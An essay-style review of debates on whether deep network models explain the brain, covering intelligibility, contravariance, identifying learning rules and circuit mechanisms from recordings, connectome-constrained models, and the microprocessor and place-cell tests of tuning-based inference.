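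In 2012 Sussillo and colleagues trained a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, to associate neural activity with movements. It reached targets faster than a standard linear decoder, but the researchers could not describe in words how it converted firing rates into a movement. Researchers modeling the retina and visual cortex have similarly moved from linear-nonlinear models to deep networks, like the one Du and colleagues fitted to mouse V1.

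According to Chirimuuta, the older models were intelligible partly because they were nearly linear and scientists could write down the function they computed. They were also built on an explicit assumption about what the cells do, and often came with a diagram of a circuit that could do it. A network trained only to fit responses predicts better because it approximates a complicated nonlinear function, but that complexity also makes it hard to understand. She doesn't expect better tools to remove this trade-off, because equations extracted from a trained network would still be nonlinear and have far more terms than the old ones. Her claim is about networks that scientists use as general-purpose function fitters, and applies only partly to networks meant to resemble the anatomy of the visual system.

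Her cases show that some intelligible models were inaccurate, but not that accurate models have to be unintelligible. The Transmitter's essay on AI and understanding points out that Hodgkin and Huxley captured the nerve impulse with four variables and a handful of parameters. It also describes a network that learned to predict the movements of simulated planets without finding the compact laws that govern them. An opaque model that predicts V1 well is therefore poor evidence that V1 has no simple description.

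Chirimuuta argues that if models with false assumptions, such as the population vector, can give people understanding, then understanding can't simply consist in knowing true explanations. Her book *The Brain Abstracted* (2024) extends this to science in general. In *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things*, her summary of the book's conclusions, she calls her position haptic realism, after the sense of active touch. On this view, scientists learn about nature by handling and reshaping it, and what they come to understand is partly their own construction, such as a specially bred animal or an idealised model. These constructions normally help because people make them simple enough to follow. She thinks neuroscience is now in a strange position because it uses artificial networks as stand-ins for the brain, although their makers do not understand them well either.

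### Explaining without being understood

Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that Chirimuuta confuses understanding a model with using a model to understand the brain. They grant that individual models may become harder to understand as their predictions improve, but argue that neuroscientists want to understand phenomena such as colour vision, which does not require a simple model. On their account, a person grasps a phenomenon to the extent that they can make rough predictions about it without exact calculation, answer a wide range of questions about it, and intervene on it or at least describe how to. A complicated network can help with all of these if someone interprets it.

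The distinction is sound, but the reply depends on that work being feasible. Crook and Kästner themselves separate two obstacles. Training a network does not explain it, and the explanation that researchers eventually extract may not be simple. Analysis can overcome the first obstacle. But if the explanation is not simple, it is unclear where the rough predictions would come from, unless the network helps researchers find a simpler regularity that they can use without the network.

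Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, makes a related criticism of Lillicrap and Kording, using de Regt's distinction between understanding a theory and understanding a phenomenon. Lillicrap and Kording's demand for compactness concerns understanding a theory, which means being able to use it. De Regt thinks this is necessary for understanding a phenomenon, but it is not sufficient, since people can fully understand a theory that is wrong. Thompson adds that scientists' standards of intelligibility change as they acquire new tools and skills, and that preferring simple theories could lead them away from a true but complicated explanation.

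Craver and Kaplan went further in a 2020 paper and separated explaining from being understood. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* (Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, 2025) describes their view as allowing that a model can explain even if people understand it only minimally. This fits their earlier requirement that a model's variables correspond to parts of the mechanism, because that correspondence does not depend on who reads the model. Craver also distrusts the feeling of understanding, writing in a passage Thompson quotes that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding".

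If an explanation doesn't have to be something people can grasp, it doesn't depend on anyone's taste or training. But a complete and accurate cell-by-cell simulation of a brain would then explain everything the brain does, even if nobody could use it to answer a question without running it. Neuroscientists would still want what Lillicrap and Kording call understanding.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding something through a machine-learned model is uncertainty about the link between the model and its target, and that the model's opacity matters less. Even if researchers worked out exactly how a network recognises a cat, they would still need evidence that the brain does it the same way. The usual evidence is a regression that converts the activity of many network units into one neuron's firing rate. These conversions are themselves difficult to interpret,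 as Colaço and colleagues note, and would remain so even if the networks were more transparent.

### What a hard task rules out

Cao and Yamins accept that a trained network may have no short formula, but deny that this makes it unintelligible. In the companion to their paper on mapping models to mechanisms, they describe intelligibility as understanding how a system's behaviour depends on the factors responsible for it, including its parts and the task that shaped it.

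Cao and Yamins use V1 as their example. In 1996 Olshausen and Field trained a one-layer network to transmit images accurately while keeping its total activity low, and it developed striped filters much like V1 receptive fields. Later networks, trained on the harder task of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, predicted V1 responses better than that network or the Gabor function. Cao and Yamins infer that V1 cells respond as they do because later stages of the visual system need such input to recognise objects, a reason that a person can grasp even if they can't follow the network.

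The inference works only if there are few ways to do the task. Cao and Yamins argue that harder tasks have fewer solutions, which they call the contravariance principle. They count one task as harder than another if every system that solves it can also solve the other. Many networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer could classify real photographs. A brain and a network that both succeed at the harder task are therefore more likely to work alike. For this reason, they advise experimenters, who usually simplify tasks, to use difficult, natural ones from the start. They say the principle can fail if the task was too easy to constrain evolution much, or if one solution spread by historical accident.

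But a task with fewer solutions doesn't necessarily have more similar ones. If an easy task had a hundred solutions and a hard one had two, those two could be as different as any of the hundred. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove theorems that partly close this gap in the argument. Consider two networks whose units output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged. Suppose linear conversions turn one network's activity into the other's, both at the inputs to a layer's units and at the inputs to the next layer. Each unit's output bends where its input crosses zero. A linear conversion can stretch and mix signals but can't remove a bend, so the two networks must bend at the same places, and the units the task uses must match one to one. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task requires at least 600 of them, at least 600 have a counterpart in the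 other network.

Another of their theorems shows that if two networks have no redundant units and agree, up to a linear conversion, at a late layer, then their earlier layers almost always agree as well. Weights chosen at random would have no chance of producing an exception. But trained weights are not random, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether training tends to produce the exceptions and whether brains are free of redundancy. They speculate that evolution favours brains without redundancy because such brains use less energy. Agreement at the late layer is also a strong assumption, since two networks can label every photograph correctly while their final layers differ in other ways.

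The evidence from trained networks is mixed. Yamins and Nayebi cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025) in which recurrent networks trained separately on harder tasks developed more similar patterns of activity over time, although their weights became more different. But the networks that can track position without their grid units have redundancy, and not all of them depend on the solution that rats seem to use. Tracking position may be too easy a task to make networks converge on one solution.

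Even if a task allowed only one solution, knowing the task would explain why the visual system has certain responses, but not how the solution works. To predict how silencing a particular group of cells would affect a monkey's perception, someone would still have to run the network or find a description of it that they could reason with.

### Whether recordings can identify a learning rule

Lillicrap and Kording's alternative is useful only if neuroscientists can find out which learning rule a brain uses. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) tested whether this is possible using artificial networks, whose learning rules they knew. They trained 1,056 networks, each with one of four learning rules, and varied the architecture, task and training settings. Two rules were variants of backpropagation, which calculates how to change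 each weight by sending errors backwards through the network's own connections. Brains have no obvious way of doing this. The other two, feedback alignment and information alignment, send errors back through a separate set of connections, which is biologically more plausible.

During training, they measured simple statistics of each layer, such as the median weight or the overall size of its activity. They then trained a classifier on three quarters of the networks to identify the learning rule from these statistics, and tested it on the rest. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best classifier was right more than 99% of the time for every rule. It did nearly as well on architectures that were not in its training data, but worse on some new tasks.

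Experimenters never have such complete data, so Nayebi and colleagues added noise and hid most of the units. For one architecture, the classifier chose between the two more plausible rules, so guessing would be right half the time. With activity from only 0.003% of the units, which is comparable to recording a few hundred neurons in visual cortex, it identified the rule 82% to 84% of the time at every noise level. With weights, which correspond to synaptic strengths, it was right 74% of the time without noise and about 52% with the most noise. Measurements spread widely over training were more informative than the same number taken close together.

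The result is encouraging, but the classifier was trained on labelled examples of every rule it had to recognise. A brain may use none of the four, or different rules in different places, and the classifier would still output one of the four. Existing recordings may also be unsuitable for identifying learning rules. Nayebi and colleagues cite a study by Kunin and colleagues (2020), which found that many classes of learning rule could not be distinguished from average responses in the inferior temporal cortex of adult monkeys passively viewing images, even when the architecture was fixed. To identify a rule, experimenters would probably have to record repeatedly while an animal learns. The data would still be neural responses, but they would show how those responses change.

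Architectures and objectives may be just as hard to identify. *Beyond the reducing valve* (2026) cites a large comparison in which networks with qualitatively different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual representations almost equally well. This is also a problem for Cao and Yamins, because a good prediction then does not show which task shaped the visual system.

A learning rule would also leave some things unexplained. It could help predict how unusual experience changes an animal's vision, or help explain why practice improves a skill. But a neurologist with an adult patient usually needs to know what the existing connections do, and these can differ greatly between two brains with the same learning rule.

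### Which disagreements are real

Colaço and colleagues, whose group includes Craver, think the plain question of whether deep networks explain the visual system is badly posed. They ask people to follow five guidelines:

1. Define "explanation".
2. Specify what about the system the model is meant to explain.
3. Specify which features of the model are supposed to match the system.
4. Ask how much explanatory information the model contains, since a single model is rarely a complete explanation.
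5. Clarify how much has to be intelligible, and to whom.

Some of the disagreements above mostly disappear under these guidelines. Craver and Kaplan could agree with de Regt on every fact about a network and still differ over whether to call it an explanation. Cao and Yamins want to know why V1 has the responses it has, whereas Chirimuuta asks what function its cells compute, so the same network could help with one question and not the other. Learning by backpropagation doesn't count against a model if its makers never claimed that the brain learns that way. A network that is opaque to most neuroscientists may be less opaque to people who train networks for a living.

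Other disagreements are about facts. Many modellers match the successive layers of a network to successive visual areas. Sexton and Love (2022) tested this by translating recorded brain activity into the activity of a network's layers. Even activity from early visual areas reproduced the network's performance only when they matched it to a late layer. Colaço and colleagues count this as a substantive objection, and no definition of "explanation" would remove it. It is also a factual question whether hard tasks force brains and networks into the same solution.

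The guidelines also leave open how much intelligibility is enough. Colaço and colleagues say only that it depends on the context. Someone who wants a theory they can reason with and someone satisfied with an accurate simulation can therefore both follow all five guidelines and still disagree about when neuroscience has reached its goal. The guidelines also can't show whether there is a short description of what a brain has learned. Lillicrap and Kording suggested looking for one first in networks trained on ImageNet, where researchers have all the weights and can run any experiment. If none is found, they would like someone to look for a proof that such a description is impossible.

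## Whether input-output data can pick out one mechanism

Before neuroscientists can look for a short description of the brain's mechanism, they have to know which mechanism the brain has, and quite different ones can produce the same responses. Take two imaginary cells. Cell A fires at twice the strength of its input s, so r = 2s. Cell B excites itself through a connection of strength 0.5, and its firing rate obeys

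τ·dr/dt = −r + 0.5r + s

where τ is a time constant of, say, 10 milliseconds. When B's rate stops changing, the left side is zero, which leaves 0.5r = s, or r = 2s. An input of 10 units makes either cell settle at 20 spikes per second, and the two cells have the same tuning curve.

Cutting B's self-connection removes the term 0.5r, so B settles at r = s and its response falls by half. A has no self-connection to cut. Philosophers of science use the word underdetermination for cases like this, in which the same data fit several mechanisms.

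An experimenter who can't cut anything could instead compare how quickly the cells respond. Collecting the terms in B's equation gives 2τ·dr/dt = −r + 2s, so B approaches its final rate with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. Ten milliseconds after the input switches on, B has reached only about 8 spikes per second. If A has a time constant of 10 milliseconds, it will have reached about 13 by then, and one good recording can distinguish the cells. But if A's time constant is also 20 milliseconds, it obeys exactly the same equation as B, and no stimulus, even one that varies over time, can tell them apart.

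This problem has arisen in research on the motor cortex. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* describes a network model fitted to recordings, in which both the connections between cells and the input from outside were unknown. A wide range of connection strengths fitted the data about equally well. The range ran from no connections between cells, with outside input driving all the activity as in cell A, to strong connections that depended on the cells' preferred directions.

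### Machines nobody can tell apart

The mathematician Edward Moore studied the general problem in a 1956 paper, *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*. His machines have a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine from one state to another, and the state determines the output. The experimenter can feed in any sequence of inputs and watch the outputs, but can't open the machine. Two states are equivalent if every sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both. No experiment of this kind can tell apart machines that differ only by equivalent states.

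For example, a lamp that goes on and off at the press of a button needs two states. Another lamp might count presses from 0 to 3, lighting up at 1 and 3, and then start again at 0. Its states 0 and 2 are equivalent, and so are 1 and 3. Nobody can find out which lamp they have by pressing the button, although the two have different parts and would fail in different ways.

Moore also proved that an experimenter who knows nothing about a machine beforehand can never identify it with a finite experiment, because some other machine would give the same results and differ only in a further test. For example, a lamp could work normally for a thousand presses and then stop. But he found that a finite experiment is enough if the experimenter knows that the machine has at most a certain number of states, that no two of them are equivalent, and that the machine can get from any state to any other.

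### Networks whose outputs reveal their wiring

The outputs of some artificial networks determine the network almost completely. Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, proved this for layered networks in which each unit applies tanh, an S-shaped function, to a weighted sum of its inputs plus a threshold. Someone who knew the exact output for every input could in principle work out the number of layers, the number of units in each, and every weight and threshold. The only remaining ambiguity is that one can relabel the units within a layer, or reverse the sign of a unit's threshold and of all the weights into and out of it, without changing the output.

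Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, sketch the proof. It treats the input t as a complex number. The function they use, tanh(x/2), stays between −1 and 1 for ordinary numbers but becomes infinite when x is an odd multiple of πi. A first-layer unit with weight w and threshold θ therefore becomes infinite at

t = ((2m + 1)πi − θ)/w

for every whole number m. On a plot of the complex numbers, these points form an evenly spaced vertical column. If w is 2 and θ is −3, the column stands at 1.5 and its points are π apart. Reading backwards, the spacing gives the size of w and the position gives the ratio of θ to w. A weight of −2 with a threshold of 3 would produce the same column, which is the sign ambiguity. Infinities from deeper layers crowd around those of the layer before, so the number of levels of crowding gives the number of layers, and the pattern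 within each crowd gives the weights.

The theorem requires, among other conditions, that no weight is zero and that no two thresholds in a layer have the same absolute value. Without such conditions, a layer might contain two units with identical incoming weights and thresholds, and the output would depend only on the sum of their outgoing weights.

In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) turned a similar result into a working procedure. Like Yamins and Nayebi, they studied units that pass on only positive input. The graph of such a network's output consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, and each crease marks the inputs at which some unit switches on or off. A first-layer unit that computes 3x + 4y − 12 leaves a straight crease along the line 3x + 4y = 12. A later unit's crease bends wherever it crosses an earlier unit's crease, because the earlier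 unit's switching changes the later one's input. The straight creases give the first layer's weights, and the sharpness of each bend gives the weight between two units. Each unit's scale remains unknown, because doubling everything that enters a unit and halving what leaves it doesn't change the network's output.

Their algorithm queries the network at points along a line, finds where the slope changes, and traces the creases from there. They tried it on untrained networks, networks trained to read handwritten digits, and networks that had memorised 1,000 arbitrary points. It recovered the first layer of networks with two or more hidden layers very accurately, and the number of queries grew only in proportion to the number of units. It also recovered most of the second layer in small two-layer networks. No method could have recovered some of the missing weights, because if a second-layer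 unit is always off when a particular first-layer unit is on, slightly changing the weight between them has no effect on the output.

These theorems do not contradict Moore's. Moore's experimenter may be facing any machine, whereas Fefferman, like Rolnick and Körding, assumes that the experimenter already knows the kind of network and unit. Among such networks, nearly every function comes from only one set of weights, apart from the symmetries. The conditions on weights and thresholds serve the same purpose as Moore's ban on equivalent states. Prior knowledge would also help with cells A and B, because someone who knew that both had a time constant of 10 milliseconds could tell them apart by timing.

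Brains don't meet these conditions. Nobody knows the exact family of equations that neurons obey, and cortical neurons form loops, which neither theorem covers. The theorems hold for almost all weights, but a brain with duplicate cells would be an exception, and evolution may well favour such redundancy. Both theorems also assume exact outputs and unlimited queries. Rolnick and Körding acknowledge that adding noise to the output defeats their method. Fefferman's proof is even more fragile, because the infinities it relies on can be completely different for two functions that agree to many decimal places on ordinary inputs. An experimenter recording a noisy neuron for an afternoon is much closer to Moore's situation. Rolnick and Körding do hope that their approach could one day be used to infer unrecorded cells in V1 from the outputs of recorded ones, though they call this application speculative.

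### One rhythm, many circuits

Biologists have good evidence that this problem arises in biology as well as in mathematics. In lobsters, a small cluster of neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of cells that control stomach muscles fire bursts in a fixed order. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely a circuit's parts must be set to produce this rhythm.

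They simulated a circuit of three model cells joined by seven synapses. Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to nearly fix the receiving cell's voltage. Two of the cells had five versions each, and the third had six. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations (5⁶ × 6⁴). They then measured 15 features of the rhythm in 99 real lobsters, such as its period and the length of each burst. They accepted a simulated circuit only if every feature was within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average.

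The test accepted 452,516 circuits, or 2.2%. They included all 150 combinations of cell versions, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. Prinz and colleagues also applied a stricter test. They picked a fast, a medium and a slow circuit, and for each one collected the other circuits that matched it to within 10% on all 15 features. The groups contained 534, 633 and 207 circuits, and within each group most synapses still varied over the whole range.

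The rhythm ruled out nearly 98% of the candidates. It also narrowed the strength of one connection, which exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the accepted circuits and is weak in the animal. But the other six strengths cannot be inferred from the rhythm.

In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of simulations can show that real animals are built with such different parameters. That is a reasonable objection to a claim about lobsters, but underdetermination requires only that different circuits *could* produce the rhythm, and the simulations establish that for model cells of this kind. However, Prinz and colleagues compared only the circuits' normal output, and they suggest that requiring a circuit to respond properly to the chemicals that modulate it might exclude many more. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* makes a similar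 point about injecting current into one cell of a rhythmic circuit. The current shifts the timing of the rhythm, and the size of the shift can reveal connection strengths that are not apparent from the undisturbed rhythm.

### Recording every neuron

Abhranil Das and Ila Fiete's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020) shows that working out a circuit's connections from the joint activity of its cells can fail when the network has strong recurrent connections. The estimated connections are systematically wrong even when every neuron is recorded, however much data one collects.

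The usual error is to find connections that don't exist. Suppose cell 1 excites cell 2, which excites cell 3. Cells 1 and 3 will tend to fire together, although nothing joins them directly. A statistical model with the right equation for cell 2 would attribute the whole correlation to the route through cell 2. If the equation is slightly wrong, some of the correlation is left unexplained, and the best fit includes a false connection from 1 to 3. More data makes this wrong estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) calls such a mismatch inevitable in the real world, since nobody has the right equation. In a strongly recurrent network, almost every cell's activity correlates with every other's, so the error can occur between many pairs of cells.

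Das and Fiete's remedy is a crude intervention. The experimenter briefly suppresses the network with a simple input and records while activity is far from its usual equilibrium, presumably before it has had time to spread around every loop. Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020) quotes their view that this works better than applying sophisticated algorithms to ordinary recordings.

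Models that fit tuning and connections together have a related problem. They attribute a neuron's spikes to a combination of the stimulus, the other recorded cells and unrecorded influences, and several combinations may fit equally well. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* found that this makes the estimates systematically wrong. That is worse than making them imprecise, because the results give no sign of the error. Deciding which parameters belong in the model before estimating their values reduced the error.

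### A good fit with the wrong dynamics

In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (2024), Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues tested whether a model can get individual connections wrong and still capture how the circuit works as a whole. They used simulated circuits that keep a running total of their input, as an animal might when it weighs evidence over several seconds.

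Neuroscientists have proposed two main ways for neurons whose activity fades quickly to hold a total that long. The first is the line attractor, which works like cell B on a larger scale. A self-connection of strength λ changes the time constant from τ to τ/(1 − λ), so a λ of 0.5 gives 2τ, as in cell B, and a λ of 0.99 gives 100τ. In a line attractor, the connections among many neurons make one pattern of activity sustain itself with a λ very close to 1, so the total hardly decays. The second is a feedforward chain, in which each pattern of activity excites the next and then dies away. A chain of 100 stages can hold the total for roughly 100τ.

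Qian and colleagues built a line attractor circuit and a chain circuit, recorded 5% of the neurons in each, and fitted a standard linear model with five hidden variables to each set of recordings. Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well. The researchers then applied a published criterion that counts a circuit as an approximate line attractor if its longest time constant is more than twice the next longest. Both models had ratios above 64, so the criterion correctly identified the attractor but also misclassified the chain as one.

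The error arises because five short-lived variables can pass a signal along for only about five steps, so the model can hold a total for longer only if one variable sustains itself. For a simplified version of the problem, Qian and colleagues proved that if the number of recorded neurons stays fixed while the chain gets longer, the largest λ in the fitted model approaches 1, even though every λ in the real chain is zero. The common practice of choosing the smallest number of hidden variables that fits the data makes this error more likely. In further simulations with nonlinear neurons, four fitting methods all produced stable states or cycles that the original circuit did not have, and adding extra units to represent the unrecorded neurons did not fix this.

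The method did recognise the real line attractor, so it errs mostly by finding line attractors where there are none. Researchers have used such fits to propose line attractors in living animals, including one for aggression in the hypothalamus. Those proposals may be right, but the fits are weak evidence because a chain could have produced them too. Qian and colleagues recommend testing such claims by perturbing the neurons directly, which other groups have begun to do.

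The problem arises even for a single neuron. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) tests whether models trained on the current and voltage of a simulated Hodgkin-Huxley neuron can recover its hidden variables and the rules by which those variables change. It concludes that recovering the hidden variables is not enough to show that a model has the right mechanism.

Interventions can make such inferences more reliable. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) gives conditions under which noisy recordings that include interventions identify a circuit's dynamics up to an affine map, so the recovered hidden variables may be stretched, mixed or shifted versions of the true ones. This would be enough to tell a line attractor from a chain, because stretching and mixing the variables leaves λ unchanged, but it would not show which cells do what. One condition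 is that different internal states would produce different recordings if there were no noise. A recording of 5% of a long chain does not meet this condition, because many of the chain's states would look the same in so few neurons.

### Adding the wiring

The network theorems succeed because they start from a narrow family of candidates. Biologists can also use anatomy to narrow the candidates. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) tested how much this helps in a simulated zebrafish whose circuit was known. In that circuit, one group of neurons drives another. A model fitted without anatomical information largely missed this and instead used false connections within the second group. When the researchers specified which cells in the first group connect to which in the second, but not how strongly, the fitted model recovered both the signs of the connections and the pattern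 of their strengths. It also settled down correctly after a disturbance, whereas the unconstrained model oscillated.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modeled the fruit fly's motion pathways using a connectome, a map of the synapses between neurons that researchers trace in electron microscope images. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that cells of the same type share the same properties and that a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses. This left 734 unknown numbers, whereas a model without the wiring would have had well over a million. They set the unknowns by training the network to estimate motion in film clips, and used no recordings of neural activity.

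They trained 50 such models from the same wiring and compared the ten that did the task best with results from 26 earlier studies. Experimenters had established whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to light or dark, and the ten models' typical prediction was right for all 32. The models also predicted the roles of the T4 and T5 motion detectors and predicted that the cells providing their input do not detect direction.

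Both the wiring and training on the task were necessary for good predictions. Models with the true wiring and random values for the unknowns got most preferences for light or dark right but predicted direction selectivity poorly. Models trained on the task did badly when they included only the connections between cell types and not those between individual cells.

Even together, the two constraints did not pick out one mechanism. The real T4c cell, a subtype of T4, prefers upward motion. The 50 models fell into three groups, in which T4c preferred upward motion, preferred downward motion or had no preference. Their average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the group that matched the real cell did best, but only by a small margin. In the downward group, two of the cell types that inhibit T4c, Mi4 and Mi9, had swapped their preferences for light and dark. A researcher could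 therefore reject the models that were wrong about Mi4 and Mi9 by recording only from T4c.

A model can also have the right tuning but produce it by a different mechanism from the fly's. In the best models, T4 cells become selective by suppressing motion in the wrong direction, without amplifying motion in the right one. Some voltage recordings agree with this, but Haag and colleagues found both effects in real T4 cells. The model's neurons also just add up their inputs, so they cannot perform the near-multiplication that Groschner and colleagues found. The wiring diagram shows that Mi9 contacts T4, but not how the contact affects the cell's electrical resistance.

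The fly's visual system may also be an unusually favourable case. Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that wiring is more informative when each cell connects to few others, because fewer connection strengths have to be guessed. They tested this on artificial networks that read handwritten digits, treating one network as the brain and training a second with the same connections. The typical correlation between matching units was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed and 0.38 when 80% did. If the second network also started with rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation exceeded 0.9 at every density.

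Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a theory of when a network's wiring is enough to predict its activity. They used pairs of simulated networks, a "teacher" that represents the brain and a "student" trained to imitate it. Both have the same connections, but the student starts with the wrong values for the neuron and synapse properties that a connectome does not show. In a talk on this work, Beiran (2024) reported that the wiring often does not determine the activity, even for a network that performs a specific task, so a student can have the teacher's connections and perform the same task with different activity.

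Recording a small subset of the teacher's neurons, and training the student to match them, can remove this ambiguity. A likely reason is that few unknowns remain once the wiring is known. A network of 1,000 neurons has a million possible connections, but if these are known and each neuron has two unknown properties, such as its threshold and its sensitivity, only 2,000 numbers are missing. In a recurrent network, each recorded neuron also depends on many of the unrecorded ones, so a mistake about their properties tends to produce a mismatch with the recording. Qian and colleagues did not give their student networks the wiring. The networks had to infer the connections of the whole circuit from 5% of its cells, and they could fit those data with a mechanism that the circuit did not have.

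## Whether selectively responding units are the parts that do the work

Simulated circuits are good tests of a method because researchers already know how they work and can check the method's answer. Much of the research on tuning assumes that a cell that responds selectively to something has a job connected with it. Researchers can also use simulated circuits to test this assumption, and have tried it on a computer chip and on trained networks. Others have tested it directly by switching selective cells on or off in living brains.

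### A chip as a laboratory animal

In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. He imagined biologists shooting many identical radios with metal particles at short range and noting which damaged components went with which faults. They would learn which components a radio needs for which functions, but they would still be far from knowing how it turns a signal into sound.

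Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried something similar on a more complicated machine, the MOS 6502 processor. It was used in the Apple I, and a nearly identical chip ran the Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. A transistor is a switch controlled by an electrical signal. The group's reconstruction was accurate enough for a simulated chip to run commercial games, and Jonas and Kording used Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three "behaviours".

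Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, and moves on to the next. An instruction might tell it to add the numbers in two registers, small stores that hold one byte each. The circuit that adds them is made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead to a description like this.

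They began with the chip's wiring and then removed transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games from loading. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of the games. These transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that any program can use, so a researcher who found one whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong would be wrong to conclude that it was specialised for that game. For example, a transistor might help carry a 1 from one column of a sum to the next. If it were removed, only games whose opening instructions needed that carry would fail to load.

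Jonas and Kording plotted tuning curves by counting each transistor's switches from off to on as spikes and comparing its spike rate with the brightness of the pixel most recently sent to the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned, some with a single peak like that of a V1 cell's orientation curve. They displayed five of these transistors and knew from the chip's design that none was directly related to pixel brightness. They suggest the tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game.

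This is a weaker test than a typical V1 experiment. Pixel brightness is an output of the chip, not something the researchers set. Under Weichwald and colleagues' rules, the curves therefore could not show that brightness affected the transistors. They are more like the motor cortex cell's cosine curve than an orientation curve, but neuroscientists often draw conclusions from the first kind too.

The other analyses found real structure but little that would help someone explain the chip. An algorithm that sorted transistors by their connections found several "types", although the chip has only one physical type. Some of the algorithm's groups corresponded to real roles, such as storing a digital state. Pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, yet assuming they were independent gave badly wrong predictions of how many would be active together. Average activity in small regions had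 rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. Another method infers that one signal influences a second if the first helps predict the second. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic, but missed the influence in the other direction. Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals. Some of these matched the chip's two-phase clock, and one matched the signal for switching between reading and writing memory.

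### Whether the comparison is fair

Jonas presented the work at a workshop at MIT in 2015. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some of the audience said they had had the same idea years earlier, and others told him he was attacking a straw man. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that a brain can respond differently to the same situation, has spare circuits that compensate for damage, and has no separate software, because learning changes its connections.

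The first two differences do not help neuroscience much, because variable responses make a system harder to analyse and spare circuits make it harder to learn anything by removing one cell. Jonas and Kording point out that the chip should be the easier case, since it is small and deterministic, and they could manipulate any part of it. Sejnowski's point about software is stronger, because the purpose of a transistor's activity depends on the program in memory and can change from one instruction to the next. No transistor could be specialised for Donkey Kong, because the chip's designers finished it years before anyone wrote the game. Evolution and learning can shape a group of neurons for a particular job, such as recognising faces, so tuning should be a better guide to function in a brain than in a general-purpose chip. Jonas and Kording agree that a large mammal's brain is far more specialised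 than the processor.

They also acknowledge some limits of their experiment. The simulation ran too slowly for anyone to play the games, and nobody had yet reconstructed the hardware for a joystick, so they recorded the chip only while it started each game. They had no task that isolated one operation, and they write that removing transistors could have been more informative if the chip had repeated the same sum at every step.

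A further objection is that good experimenters test hypotheses rather than varying whatever is convenient and recording everything. Someone who suspected that the chip did arithmetic could write a program that added chosen pairs of numbers, look for transistors whose state depended on a particular digit of the result, and predict which sums would go wrong without them. Jonas and Kording accept that an experimenter might find an adder this way, but only with a good understanding of binary numbers and control over the inputs to part of the chip. So their experiment is a fair criticism of collecting recordings in the hope that analysis will reveal how a system works, but not of experiments designed around a hypothesis. Jonas said much the same to Science News, arguing that the field needed to move towards testable theories. But the experimenter would still need the idea of binary arithmetic,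 which did not come from the recordings.

### Place cells in networks that do not navigate

A chip differs from a brain in many ways, so a system that learns would provide a closer test. *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* (Luo, Mok and Love, 2024) examines networks that classify photographs. It focuses on three kinds of cell found in rodents: place cells, which fire at particular locations; head-direction cells; and border cells, which fire near walls. Researchers usually regard these cells as parts of a navigation system. Luo and colleagues asked whether similar units would also appear in a network that wasn't designed to navigate.

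Researchers built a virtual laboratory and used a camera to take 24 pictures in different directions from each of 289 points in a square area. They fed the 6,936 pictures to several networks, some trained to recognise objects and others with random weights. Then they fitted linear decoders to estimate the camera's position, its heading and its distance from the nearest wall. Decoders trained on pictures from only 30% of the points did much better than chance at the remaining points, even with the untrained networks. This works with untrained networks because nearby viewpoints produce similar pictures, so even random filters have outputs that change gradually as the camera moves.

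Many units also met published criteria for place, head-direction or border cells, and many met the criteria for more than one type. Luo and colleagues ranked the units by how well they fitted each type, excluded the top-ranked ones, and refitted the decoder to the rest. Accuracy barely changed, and excluding the same number of units at random had much the same effect. Excluding the units with the largest weights in the original decoder reduced accuracy more, although some spatial information remained. Luo and colleagues concluded that the cell types are inevitable in any sufficiently complex system and may have no special role in spatial cognition.

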